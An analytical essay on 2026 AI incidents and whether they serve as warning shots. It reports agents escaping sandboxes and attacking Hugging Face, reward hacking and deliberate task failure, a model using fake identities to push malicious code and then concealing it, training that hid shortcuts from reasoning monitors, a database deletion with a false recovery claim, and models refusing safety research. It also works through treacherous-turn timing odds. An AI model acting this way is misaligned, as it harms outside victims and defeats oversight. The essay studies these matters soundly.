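*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026), written by a security engineer, makes the fullest case for blaming the humans. OpenAI had put each agent in its own container, but every agent could reach the same package service, which was connected to the internet. The agents could create a message board without breaking anything because OpenAI had given them a shared place to write files. Engineers have known for decades that such barriers fail, so they add further barriers and watch for the first breach. Horatau argues that OpenAI relied on one barrier, ignored an accurate alert, and cleaned up so poorly that another model later used leftover material to break in again.

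Other specialists had reached a similar view within days. A TechCrunch article, republished in Ukrainian by Сизов (2026) as *Помилка OpenAI призвела до злому Hugging Face на базі штучного інтелекту*, quoted the researcher Martin Boone as saying that a real sandbox should have no physical connection to the internet. Jake Williams, another security veteran, observed that people can describe the same event as a model escaping its sandbox or as a failure to build one. According to The Stack, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had received a warning that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

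In Muncaster (2026), *OpenAI*, Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep complained that everyone wanted a story about an AI that went rogue, even though people had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running after the warning signs.

The critics mostly blamed the company that had designed the test, whereas the usual reading would blame operator error. The Kemeny Commission similarly looked past the operators at Three Mile Island to their training and control room. Whoever decided on 27 June to let the test continue was the obvious person to blame, and could easily have become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. If other AI companies build their tests the same way, the critics' explanation is systemic, because it describes a fault in how people build and govern the technology.

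### A warning shot

In OpenAI's own case, no human directed the attack. Some agents wrote that breaking into Hugging Face was probably unauthorized and went ahead anyway. One stopped because of such doubts, then continued when another agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted "GO" on the message board. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

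OpenAI also found that its training had probably encouraged the behavior. Its models learn partly by reinforcement, in which a program rewards them for completing tasks. A model can earn the reward in a way its developers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software exploited a flaw to copy the original and received a high reward. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model in the breach. Every leading developer trains agents by reinforcement, so similar behavior could arise well beyond one misconfigured service.

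Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, judged the incident to be more than halfway from earlier known cases to a full AI takeover. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra 2026), she writes that those earlier cases mostly involved single agents altering a test or finding an answer file. In this incident, hundreds of agents cooperated for days, and some deliberately failed their own tasks to gather information for the rest. She thought that within six months agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company, and she doubted that people would get another warning as clear.

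Cotra's "halfway" isn't based on a measurement, and the remaining half may be much harder. The agents were easy to notice because they crashed the service they depended on, got in each other's way, and left their plans on a message board. Cotra accepts that they barely tried to hide from people, but thinks they could have tried harder if their goal had required it. The transcripts don't show whether she is right, because the agents mostly tried to hide things from a scoring program.

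Some skeptics thought the alarm served OpenAI's interests. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that investors interpret stories about dangerous models as stories about powerful ones. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), which includes his comments, notes that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called the July statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The skeptics' argument is a fair reason to discount OpenAI's choice of words. It is a weaker objection to the August report, in which the company admitted that it had missed signs for weeks and had rewarded bad behavior, and to the findings of investigators it did not pay.

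### Can both readings be true?

The two readings mostly explain different parts of the incident. The badly built test explains how the agents got out, and their training helps explain why they then attacked another company. The Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler likewise required both a software error and missing hardware protection, and fixing only one would have been a mistake.

Horatau nearly concedes this by writing that the model did "exactly what you'd expect it to do". If engineers should expect a persistent agent to attack strangers' computers whenever there is a gap in its containment, that is an important fact about the technology, and another gap elsewhere would be enough to cause another accident.

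The better objection to calling this a warning shot is that OpenAI had asked these agents to hack software and had removed the restraints that its customers' agents have. When the company reran the test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons. This supports the critics, because a precaution OpenAI already had would have prevented most of the trouble. But a small rate can matter when there are many agents. Suppose that one run in 100 led to an attack under the test settings, and one in 10,000 under the ordinary ones. A company that ran a million such tasks would still see about 100 attacks. The agents that started the message board in May also count against blaming the hacking test alone, because they were working on a spreadsheet and a protein database.

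The two sides disagree less about what to do than about how to describe the accident. Better isolation and earlier alarms would help under either reading, just as double hulls helped regardless of who was to blame for the Exxon Valdez spill. Changes to training, or slower development, are harder to justify to someone who thinks better isolation would have been enough.

### The argument over open-weight models

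People in the industry also drew a lesson about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When Hugging Face began analyzing the attack, it sent the intruder's commands to commercial AI models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because they looked like attacks. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The programmer Simon Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts the people who defend software (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

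On 24 July, many technology companies signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. Three days later, dozens of them, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, announced an alliance to develop open tools for cyberdefense. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, explains why safety advocates drew the opposite conclusion. Open-weight models were widely thought to be three to six months behind the best closed ones, so a free model might soon be able to do what OpenAI's had done. Users can sometimes remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed a ban but wanted the government to test every model above a certain capability level, open or closed, before release.

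The evidence for either policy is weaker than its supporters suggested. Perrigo reports that Hugging Face said it could detect the intrusion only with an open-weight model, but in its own disclosure the company says that its monitoring system detected the intrusion and that GLM-5.2 helped analyze it later. Vetted access to closed models, which OpenAI gave Hugging Face afterward, might also have solved the problem. However, a victim needs that access before an attack and would still have to send sensitive logs to another company. The breach is also limited evidence for the opposite policy, because it came from a closed model inside a rich laboratory. It shows what open models may later be able to do, but not what people will do with them.

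Both camps took the breach seriously but still favored much the same policies afterward. Hugging Face had long supported open models, and Anthropic had long worried about the most capable ones. An event can therefore be widely recognized as a warning without bringing people closer to agreeing on what to do.

### The same failure at other companies

Another company's agents did similar things, which suggests that OpenAI's engineers were not the whole problem. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that, the day before its admission, OpenAI had described a separate case in which a model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub. The Hugging Face breach then prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It found three cases in which its models had entered outside systems during tests, and disclosed them on 30 July. By September it had disclosed a fourth.

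Anthropic explained in its September assessment of these cases that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. That makes their behavior more excusable than that of OpenAI's agents. Anthropic still judged it misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta disclosed a break-in by one of its models on 6 August, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. A test by the UK AI Security Institute produced another case, which also raised questions about deception.

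By September, four of the leading developers had reported agents entering real systems, so the failures are hard to attribute to one careless team. The second 737 MAX crash was similar in that the same type of failure happened again with different people and a different company.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The crashes became known without anyone searching for them, whereas Anthropic found its cases by searching after OpenAI's admission. A burst of disclosures can therefore result from more searching, and is little evidence of whether such failures were becoming more common. All the companies also made mistakes in isolating their tests, so someone could still conclude that the whole industry is bad at building sandboxes. That conclusion would also be systemic, though less frightening than one about the agents' behavior.

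Specialists had seen the pattern before July. According to The Decoder, a METR report in May documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes and attempts to cover their tracks. Hardly any of this reached the wider public. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes another neglected case from April, when Anthropic mentioned deep in a 244-page document that its Mythos model had escaped a sandbox and posted on public web pages. The essay suggests that the July breach got wide attention partly because the companies stressed its importance. That is plausible, but the breach also had a victim outside OpenAI, so it could have made the news regardless of what OpenAI wrote.

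On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. US government agencies ran some of these websites. In July, one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. *Fortune* reported that the tip was marked as spam. The police said it was "unacceptable" that Anthropic took two months to find and report it.

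The false tip had many of the qualities that make an AI failure easy to dismiss. The model was small, and the tip did little damage because it was labeled as spam. But it could have wasted detectives' time or led them to suspect an innocent person. It was also easier to understand than an attack on a package service, and it involved a public body with good reason to complain.

The repeated incidents seem to have increased concern among officials and executives rather than dulling their attention, since the renewed calls for curbs reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer followed several breaches, not just OpenAI's. But attention was uneven. In early August, politicians addressed their letters to OpenAI although Anthropic had already disclosed its cases, perhaps because OpenAI's agents had found previously unknown flaws and done more damage. A company may therefore receive less attention if its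 incidents follow another company's worse ones.

The clearest repetition was inside OpenAI. The company repaired the package service in early July and resumed testing, and its agents got out again within about a day. As with the FAA's checklist reminder, people learned something when the repair failed, but the public learned of the failure too late for it to serve as a warning before the attack.

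### What the polls show

Surveys give little sign that the breach changed many minds in the United States. The best comparison is between two polls by YouGov, which offered the same answers before and after. YouGov (2026) found at the start of June that 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. A poll by YouGov (2026) that began four days after OpenAI's admission put the figure at 63%. The margin of error for the July poll was 3.3 points, and if the earlier poll's was similar, the margin for the difference is

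$$\sqrt{3.3^2 + 3.3^2} \approx 4.7$$

points. The data are therefore compatible with a small rise, a small fall or no change. Among Republicans the share fell from 66% to 56%, while among independents it rose from 59% to 65%, but such subgroups are small and their numbers jump around.

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collected five national polls from 2026. The table lists the three that included this kind of question about speed, along with YouGov's earlier polls and a Pew Research Center poll, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

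| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | People asked | AI is moving too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23–26 January | Fox News | Registered voters | 59% |
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | Adults | 63% |
| 9–11 May | YouGov (similar question) | Adults | 71% |
| 29 May–1 June | YouGov | Adults | 65% |
| 25–27 July | YouGov | Adult citizens | 63% |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC | Adults | 64% |
| 2–5 October | YouGov | Registered voters | 71% |

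The October figure is eight points higher than July's, but it covers only registered voters, who may differ from adults in general. It also matches what YouGov found with a similar question in May, two months before the breach.

Quinnipiac University has three times asked Americans, in the same words, the broader question of whether AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives. The share expecting more harm was 44% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University, 2025) and 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) reports that it was 53% in late September 2026. Most of the increase in pessimism had come before July.

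The most striking poll results from the fall have no earlier results to compare them with, so they can't show how much the breach changed opinion. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 30% of adults wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. A CBS News poll by YouGov a week earlier found that only 12% wanted companies to stop development, 43% wanted them to slow down, and 37% preferred the current pace. The share who wanted companies to stop or slow down is unlikely to have risen from 55% to 77% in a week. Quinnipiac's question, unlike CBS's, mentioned evaluating safety, which gave people a reason to support a pause and a point at which it would end.

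The trend may be flat partly because few people were left to persuade. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that in December 2025, eight in ten voters already favored a careful approach over rapid progress. People who already worry can become surer of their view, or care more about it, without changing their answer. The experiment on Cambridge Analytica found that people came to care more, but the pollsters did not measure how much respondents cared before and after the breach.

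Even after months of stories about rogue agents, 52% of respondents to the September Quinnipiac poll were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents.

### What the companies changed

Some of what followed was clearly a result of the breach. OpenAI quarantined the research model that had led the attack, tightened the isolation of its tests, and now requires automatic monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The on-call decision of 27 June would have been harder to make under that rule.

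OpenAI also paused reinforcement training on its latest models meant for release, and as of late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. These were expensive steps. It's less clear how much the breach contributed to the delay of Astra, the company's next major model. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* links to a report that OpenAI paused work on Astra because it had passed a critical threshold in hacking ability, and that Astra was not the model that breached Hugging Face. OpenAI gives the incident and Astra's abilities as separate reasons for its stronger safeguards, so it might have delayed Astra even if its agents had stayed in their sandbox. The delay was short, and by November the company had introduced an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

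The breach also did not immediately make OpenAI's leaders more patient. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that a week after the admission, chief executive Sam Altman was in Washington pressing for a speedy rollout of the company's latest model.

Anthropic's search of its records was a direct result of the breach. In October, after further disclosures of its own, the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In September, Amodei had called on the industry to moderate the pace of AI development. He had earlier written that much stronger action would need stronger evidence of danger, so he may have recognized a warning and acted on it. But he made the call after several incidents at several companies, including his own, and while AI capabilities were improving quickly, so the order of events doesn't show how much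 the Hugging Face breach contributed.

### What governments did

State and federal politicians responded within two weeks of OpenAI's admission. On 3 August, 15 Republican attorneys general wrote to the company, calling the breach "unprecedented and alarming" and telling it to preserve its records. The same day, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Altman for a briefing. Three weeks later, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena. The officials cited the breach each time, so it clearly prompted their actions. But these are inquiries and create no new duties for other developers.

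Existing reporting rules did not fit the case well. The duties in the European Union's AI Act apply once a developer puts a model on the market, as The Next Web points out, but OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage. Under the definitions described earlier, California's law does not count a break-in as a loss of control if nobody is injured. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. These records would help outsiders judge whether an agent had been told to misbehave, and that kind of evidence is still missing in this case.

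The federal government's existing plans also make it hard to measure the effect of the breach. President Trump had signed an executive order in June creating a framework for vetting the most advanced models before their release, so it cannot have been a response to events in July. In September, after Amodei's appeal, Trump rejected a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, adding that the country could have guardrails. He was making the argument about rivalry with China that Tan tries to capture in a model of an AI race, and the breach had evidently not changed what he thought the United States stood to gain.

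On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. These measures address weaknesses the breach exposed, such as unclear authority to stop a test. They would also have suited the administration, which had begun vetting models in June and was facing attacks from Democrats over AI before the midterm elections. The breach probably made it easier to ask companies for better internal controls, but the accord leaves them free to develop AI as fast as before.

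## Deception by AI systems

The agents that attacked Hugging Face left their plans on a message board, where investigators later read them. An AI system that set out to mislead people would leave much less written evidence, and if it succeeded, they would not know anything had gone wrong. Some researchers therefore expect deception to give less warning than any other kind of misalignment.

### Lies, mistakes and stories

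An AI system deceives people when it tries to make them believe something that its own information shows is false, because their belief helps it reach a goal. This definition doesn't require consciousness or malice, but a false statement alone isn't enough. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight, and a tribunal later made the airline pay him. Nothing suggests that the answer helped the chatbot reach a goal, so it was an error rather than deception. A chatbot that plays a murderer in a user's detective story and denies the crime isn't deceiving anyone either, because the user knows the denial is part of the story.

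Deception is harder to tell from error when an agent reports on its own work. Suppose a coding agent says that its program passed every test when three had failed. The user reads the same report whether the agent misread the results, which would be an error, or saw the failures and reported success because its training had rewarded such reports, which would be deception.

An agent's written reasoning often doesn't show whether it meant to deceive. *why do models task game*, a study mainly of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, found that models often misrepresented their work without writing down any plan to do so. Typically, a model wrote only that it would now summarize what it had done. The study leaves open whether the models intended to deceive or had a habit that happens to mislead. Models that cheated more on tasks also tended to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as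 how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. These models may have a general tendency to bluff, or their developers may have had different priorities.

This ambiguity gives companies an easy defense, which is to call a false statement a mistake. People already know that chatbots make things up, so the explanation is familiar, and in Slovic's terms a familiar mistake has little signal value.

### Evidence under the system's control

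Deception is weak on all four features that make a failure recognizable. It is less visible because the system is trying to hide what it did, and harder to attribute because investigators may find a false record of who did what. The harm may happen quickly but come to light much later, as with embezzlement. Most known cases also come from tests, where there is usually no victim.

So far, AI systems have not been good at hiding their misbehavior. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, writes that the incidents of 2026 left a great deal of evidence in the models' reasoning and in logs. In one case he cites, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, although the run continued for another two and a half hours. Rein wants developers to protect their logging tools as carefully as any other critical security system,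 because an agent that can alter the logs can remove the evidence against it.

Developers can miss a failure even when the model doesn't hide it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains why the company disclosed a fourth break-in later than the other three. The break-in happened in January, but Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that staff found only in August, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious. It found no sign that the model had tried to conceal the January break-in.

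### The argument that no useful warning will come

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI system with aims that people would reject behaves well while it is weak, because they would otherwise shut it down or retrain it, and acts on its real aims once they can no longer stop it. The argument against expecting a useful warning adds a claim about how few systems would fail in public:

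1. A system needs considerable ability before its misbehavior can frighten people.
2. With only a little more ability, it could defeat them, so few systems are ever able to frighten people but unable to win.
3. A system in that narrow range would be intelligent enough to know that it was likely to fail.
4. It would therefore wait.

If all four premises are true, people will see deception only from systems too weak to alarm anyone or from one already too strong to stop.

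The weakest premise is that the range is narrow, because its width depends on what frightens people. If a warning shot has to change the minds of half of all skeptics, perhaps only an attempted takeover would do. But scaring a country takes far less ability than conquering it, and far more people could do it. An AI system that secretly stole from thousands of customers could cause a great deal of fear while being nowhere near able to take over the world.

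An AI system's abilities improve unevenly, contrary to what the premise about self-knowledge assumes. A model can be excellent at finding software flaws but poor at judging whether anyone is watching. It might overestimate its chances of success, or fail to understand that a plan would shut down the computers it runs on. A system with a very short-term goal might also have no reason to wait, even if it understood its position perfectly.

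Waiting is a good strategy only for a system that expects to be around later. Let $p$ be its chance of success now, $q$ its chance later, and $s$ the chance that it, or a successor with the same aims, still exists by then. If success is all it cares about, it should act now when

$$p > s \times q.$$

Suppose a model's attempt would have a 1% chance of succeeding now and a 50% chance in two years. The model should act now if $s$, the chance that its successor will share its aims, is below 2%. Developers replace their models every few months, so a model that expected its successor to have different aims might well take the 1% chance, and 99 of every 100 such attempts would fail where people could see them. But developers often train a new model much as they trained the old one. If that gave the successor a 50% chance of having the same aims, waiting would be worth 25 times as much as acting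 now.

The argument also treats AI systems as if they all had the same plan. If 20 systems had different aims, and each independently had a 5% chance of acting too early, the chance that at least one would do so is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Twenty copies of one model would be much less independent, and their combined chance could be close to 5%.

In an online discussion, one critic of the argument estimated the chances of various warnings, assuming that AI improved without sudden jumps and that nobody had solved the problem by the time systems could do each kind of damage. He guessed 95% for minor lies that do some harm, 90% for crimes such as embezzlement, 60% for an event with major damage, and 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world. Although he rejected the argument, he still doubted that the most convincing of these warnings would ever come.

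Developers train out the deception they find, which removes the clumsy kind first. If any deceptive systems remain, they will be the ones that wait until they are unlikely to be caught. People would then see a few years of odd, minor lies, followed by a quiet period that could mean either that the training had worked or that the remaining deception was better hidden. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic holds a view consistent with this concern. In evhub (2025), *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but says he remains very worried about future ones.

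### Sydney and the problem of looking childish

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, threatened users after its release in February 2023. It also insisted to one user that the year was 2022 and demanded an apology when he disagreed. It claimed to have watched Microsoft's employees through their webcams, and it urged Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, to leave his wife. Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, and the strangest behavior mostly stopped.

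In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, Gwern compares early attempts at manipulation by AI systems to a small child coldly threatening to kill an adult. Adults can laugh at the threat because nearly all children grow up to be decent people. Parents whose child has a severe developmental disorder might not find it funny, because they may one day have to care for a strong 30-year-old with the self-control of a toddler. We have no good reason to assume that AI systems will grow out of bad behavior as reliably as children do.

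Gwern adds that Microsoft's patches did not fix anything fundamental. Articles and posts about Sydney spread across the internet, and developers used them to train later models. In 2024, when Sydney was already an old joke, users found that the raw version of Llama 3.1, which Meta had not yet trained to be an assistant, could imitate Sydney convincingly.

Sydney is better evidence of how people react to chatbots than of deception by them. Its claim about the webcams was false, but it looks more like an error or an improvised story than part of a plan. When a later model imitates a famous character from its training data, that is also weak evidence of that model's own aims. The people who laughed at Sydney may therefore have judged it about right, but they also got used to laughing at chatbots, which could make them slower to notice one that lied for a purpose.

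### Fake accounts on GitHub

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a hacking exercise in which each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI left the agents connected to the internet so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations outside the exercise.

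In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent other people messages and files, some of them harmful. AISI found no real damage, but thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

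Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that the agent lied because lying looked like a way to finish the task. It said this was the first time it had seen such deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Most were part of one long attack, so the number of runs with such actions is a better measure. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, or 3%, and the other five models in none of 44. The runs weren't fully independent, though, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

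This incident was more visible than most. The agent used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and the unusual traffic set off AISI's security alarm on 28 July. AISI published its findings a week later. Because a government body ran the test, outsiders did not have to rely on the developer's account. The victim, a maintainer whom AISI did not name, was much less prominent and lost only some time.

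The timing may also have reduced the effect. AISI's report came two weeks after OpenAI's admission and five days after Anthropic's. Cyber Daily's headline about the AISI incident began *Oh no, not again* (2026). One headline is weak evidence of public opinion, but it suggests that people could already mistake a new and more deceptive kind of failure for a repeat of earlier ones.

### Did the testers provoke it?

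AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable without going outside it, and the agent had no instruction to leave real people alone. These mistakes don't fully explain the behavior, because other agents misbehaved even with all the instructions they needed. The missing filters explain even less of the lying, because they block help with hacking and removing them doesn't instruct an agent to invent people.

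A better objection is that the agent may have thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. The fake identities would then be closer to role-play than to lying. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reported that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

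These results suggest that the belief in a simulation often served as an excuse. They don't prove it, because the replays really were simulations, and a model might have noticed this whatever the researchers told it. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behavior in models from other developers, and they recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a test. Anthropic, which had little reason to exaggerate its own model's faults, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

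The AISI exercise provoked the deception, much as engineers crash a car on purpose to test it. A crash test can reveal a broken seat belt, but it doesn't measure how often cars hit walls. Similarly, the exercise is good evidence that Mythos 5 would deceive strangers under some conditions, but poor evidence of how often it deceives ordinary users.

Other tests have had more reassuring results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues used four leading models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They confirmed none, though two of the Claude models often refused to take part in the research. This result is some evidence against the suspicion that testers look only for scandals.

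Some of the worst behavior also appeared outside tests. Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the alignment of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, before letting its staff use it as an agent. The review did not provoke the most concerning behavior. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company acknowledged that this behavior emerged only later, when employees were using the model under monitoring.

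A model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or better because it thinks somebody is grading it, so good results are as hard to interpret as bad ones. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. By contrast, AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

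### A penalty that taught a model to say less

Developers often rely on a model's written reasoning to see why it did something. An accident at Google showed how training can make that reasoning less informative. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking improper shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) compares the model's behavior at the beginning and end of this run.

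| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 1,260 shortcuts at the end for every 1,000 at the start, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 112 to about 459. In a similar run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about as frequent as before, so the penalty was the likely cause.

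Training rewarded reasoning that left out certain words, and the model learned to leave them out without needing a plan to deceive anyone. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses this result to illustrate why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. It also reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

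Developers can also be slow to find out how well a model controls its written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, but that nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant test did not yet exist.

Google's finding should worry specialists more than the fake accounts do, because it affects one of their main ways of noticing deception. But the public is unlikely to recognize it as a warning shot, because it has no victim and takes several paragraphs to explain.

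### An alarm that might not sound

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low, partly because a model was very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behavior without the company knowing. One limitation Anthropic listed was that its models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's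 internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Their doubt matters because the value of a clean result depends on how often the method would catch a dangerous model. Take someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerously deceptive, and suppose that the method wrongly flags 5% of safe models. If it catches 95% of dangerous ones, a clean result lowers the estimate from 20% to about 1%. If it catches only half, the estimate falls to about 12%:

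$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.50}{0.20 \times 0.50 + 0.80 \times 0.95} \approx 0.12.$$

The review also lends some support to the argument that no useful warning will come. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, their good behavior today is little evidence of how stronger ones will behave. But METR's reviewers found a gap in the evidence rather than a deceptive model, and that finding is unlikely to unite politicians.

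### A lie to a customer

People would recognize deception much more easily if it happened in a product they used. The nearest case so far involved Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was building an application in July 2025 with an AI agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it not to change anything, and then told him he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company separated its customers' test databases from their live ones.

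Lemkin was a known victim who had screenshots, and the harm was immediate. But he got his data back, the false statement about restoring it may have been an error, and separate databases would have prevented the episode. Programmers discussed it widely, and most treated it as a reason to be careful with coding agents.

A stronger case would leave less room for an innocent explanation. Suppose a bank's AI agent sends a retired teacher's savings to the wrong account. When she complains, it tells her the transfer never happened, marks her complaint as resolved, and deletes the note that would have alerted a supervisor. She has her bank statement and a copy of the conversation. The bank's logs show that the agent had already found its mistake when it denied the transfer.

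The order of events in the logs would rule out a simple error, and the agent would have deceived a real customer asking about her savings rather than an opponent in a game. The deleted note would show that the agent had also misled its overseers, which is what makes deception dangerous in more powerful systems. Investigators could then try to reproduce the deception with invented customers, much as Hager reproduced the Therac-25's malfunction. If another bank using the same model found the same behavior, it would be hard to blame the first bank's staff.

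The agent's instructions could still change how people saw the case. If the bank had told it to minimize complaints, many people would see a greedy bank rather than a misaligned AI system, and might ask for stricter banking rules. *IA caloteira* (Magalhães, 2026) reported in October that Gemini 4 had refused refunds and lied to make a profit. That finding came from a laboratory, so there was no angry customer to pursue it, and anyone who wanted to dismiss it could ask what the model had been told to maximize.

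The bank might have little reason to publicize the case, and the law might not require the developer to report it. California's rule on models that deceive their developers would probably not cover a case involving one teacher's savings. The teacher would have to take her bank statement to a reporter or a lawyer.

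## Harm done by people using AI

If a thief had used an AI system to steal the retired teacher's savings, most people would have blamed the thief. When a person intends the harm, the public has someone to be angry at and the police have someone to look for. In a war, people can blame the commander who gave the order. Somebody then has to show separately what the AI contributed, usually after everyone already has a culprit. Americans worry more about people using AI to do harm than about autonomous agents, but people who fear misuse in advance may still not see a fault in the technology after it happens.

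### What the AI added

One way to measure the AI's part is to compare the attacker's chance of success with AI, $p_1$, and without it, $p_0$. The share of successful attacks that would have failed without the AI is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}.$$

Epidemiologists use the same fraction to estimate what share of lung cancers among smokers is due to smoking. If AI raises an experienced team's chance of success from 80% to 90%, only 11% of the team's successes are due to the AI. If it raises a beginner's chance from 1% to 50%, the figure is 98%, even if the model ran the same commands for both. The fraction leaves out scale, though. If AI lets a team attack ten times as many targets with the same success rate, the team does ten times the harm.

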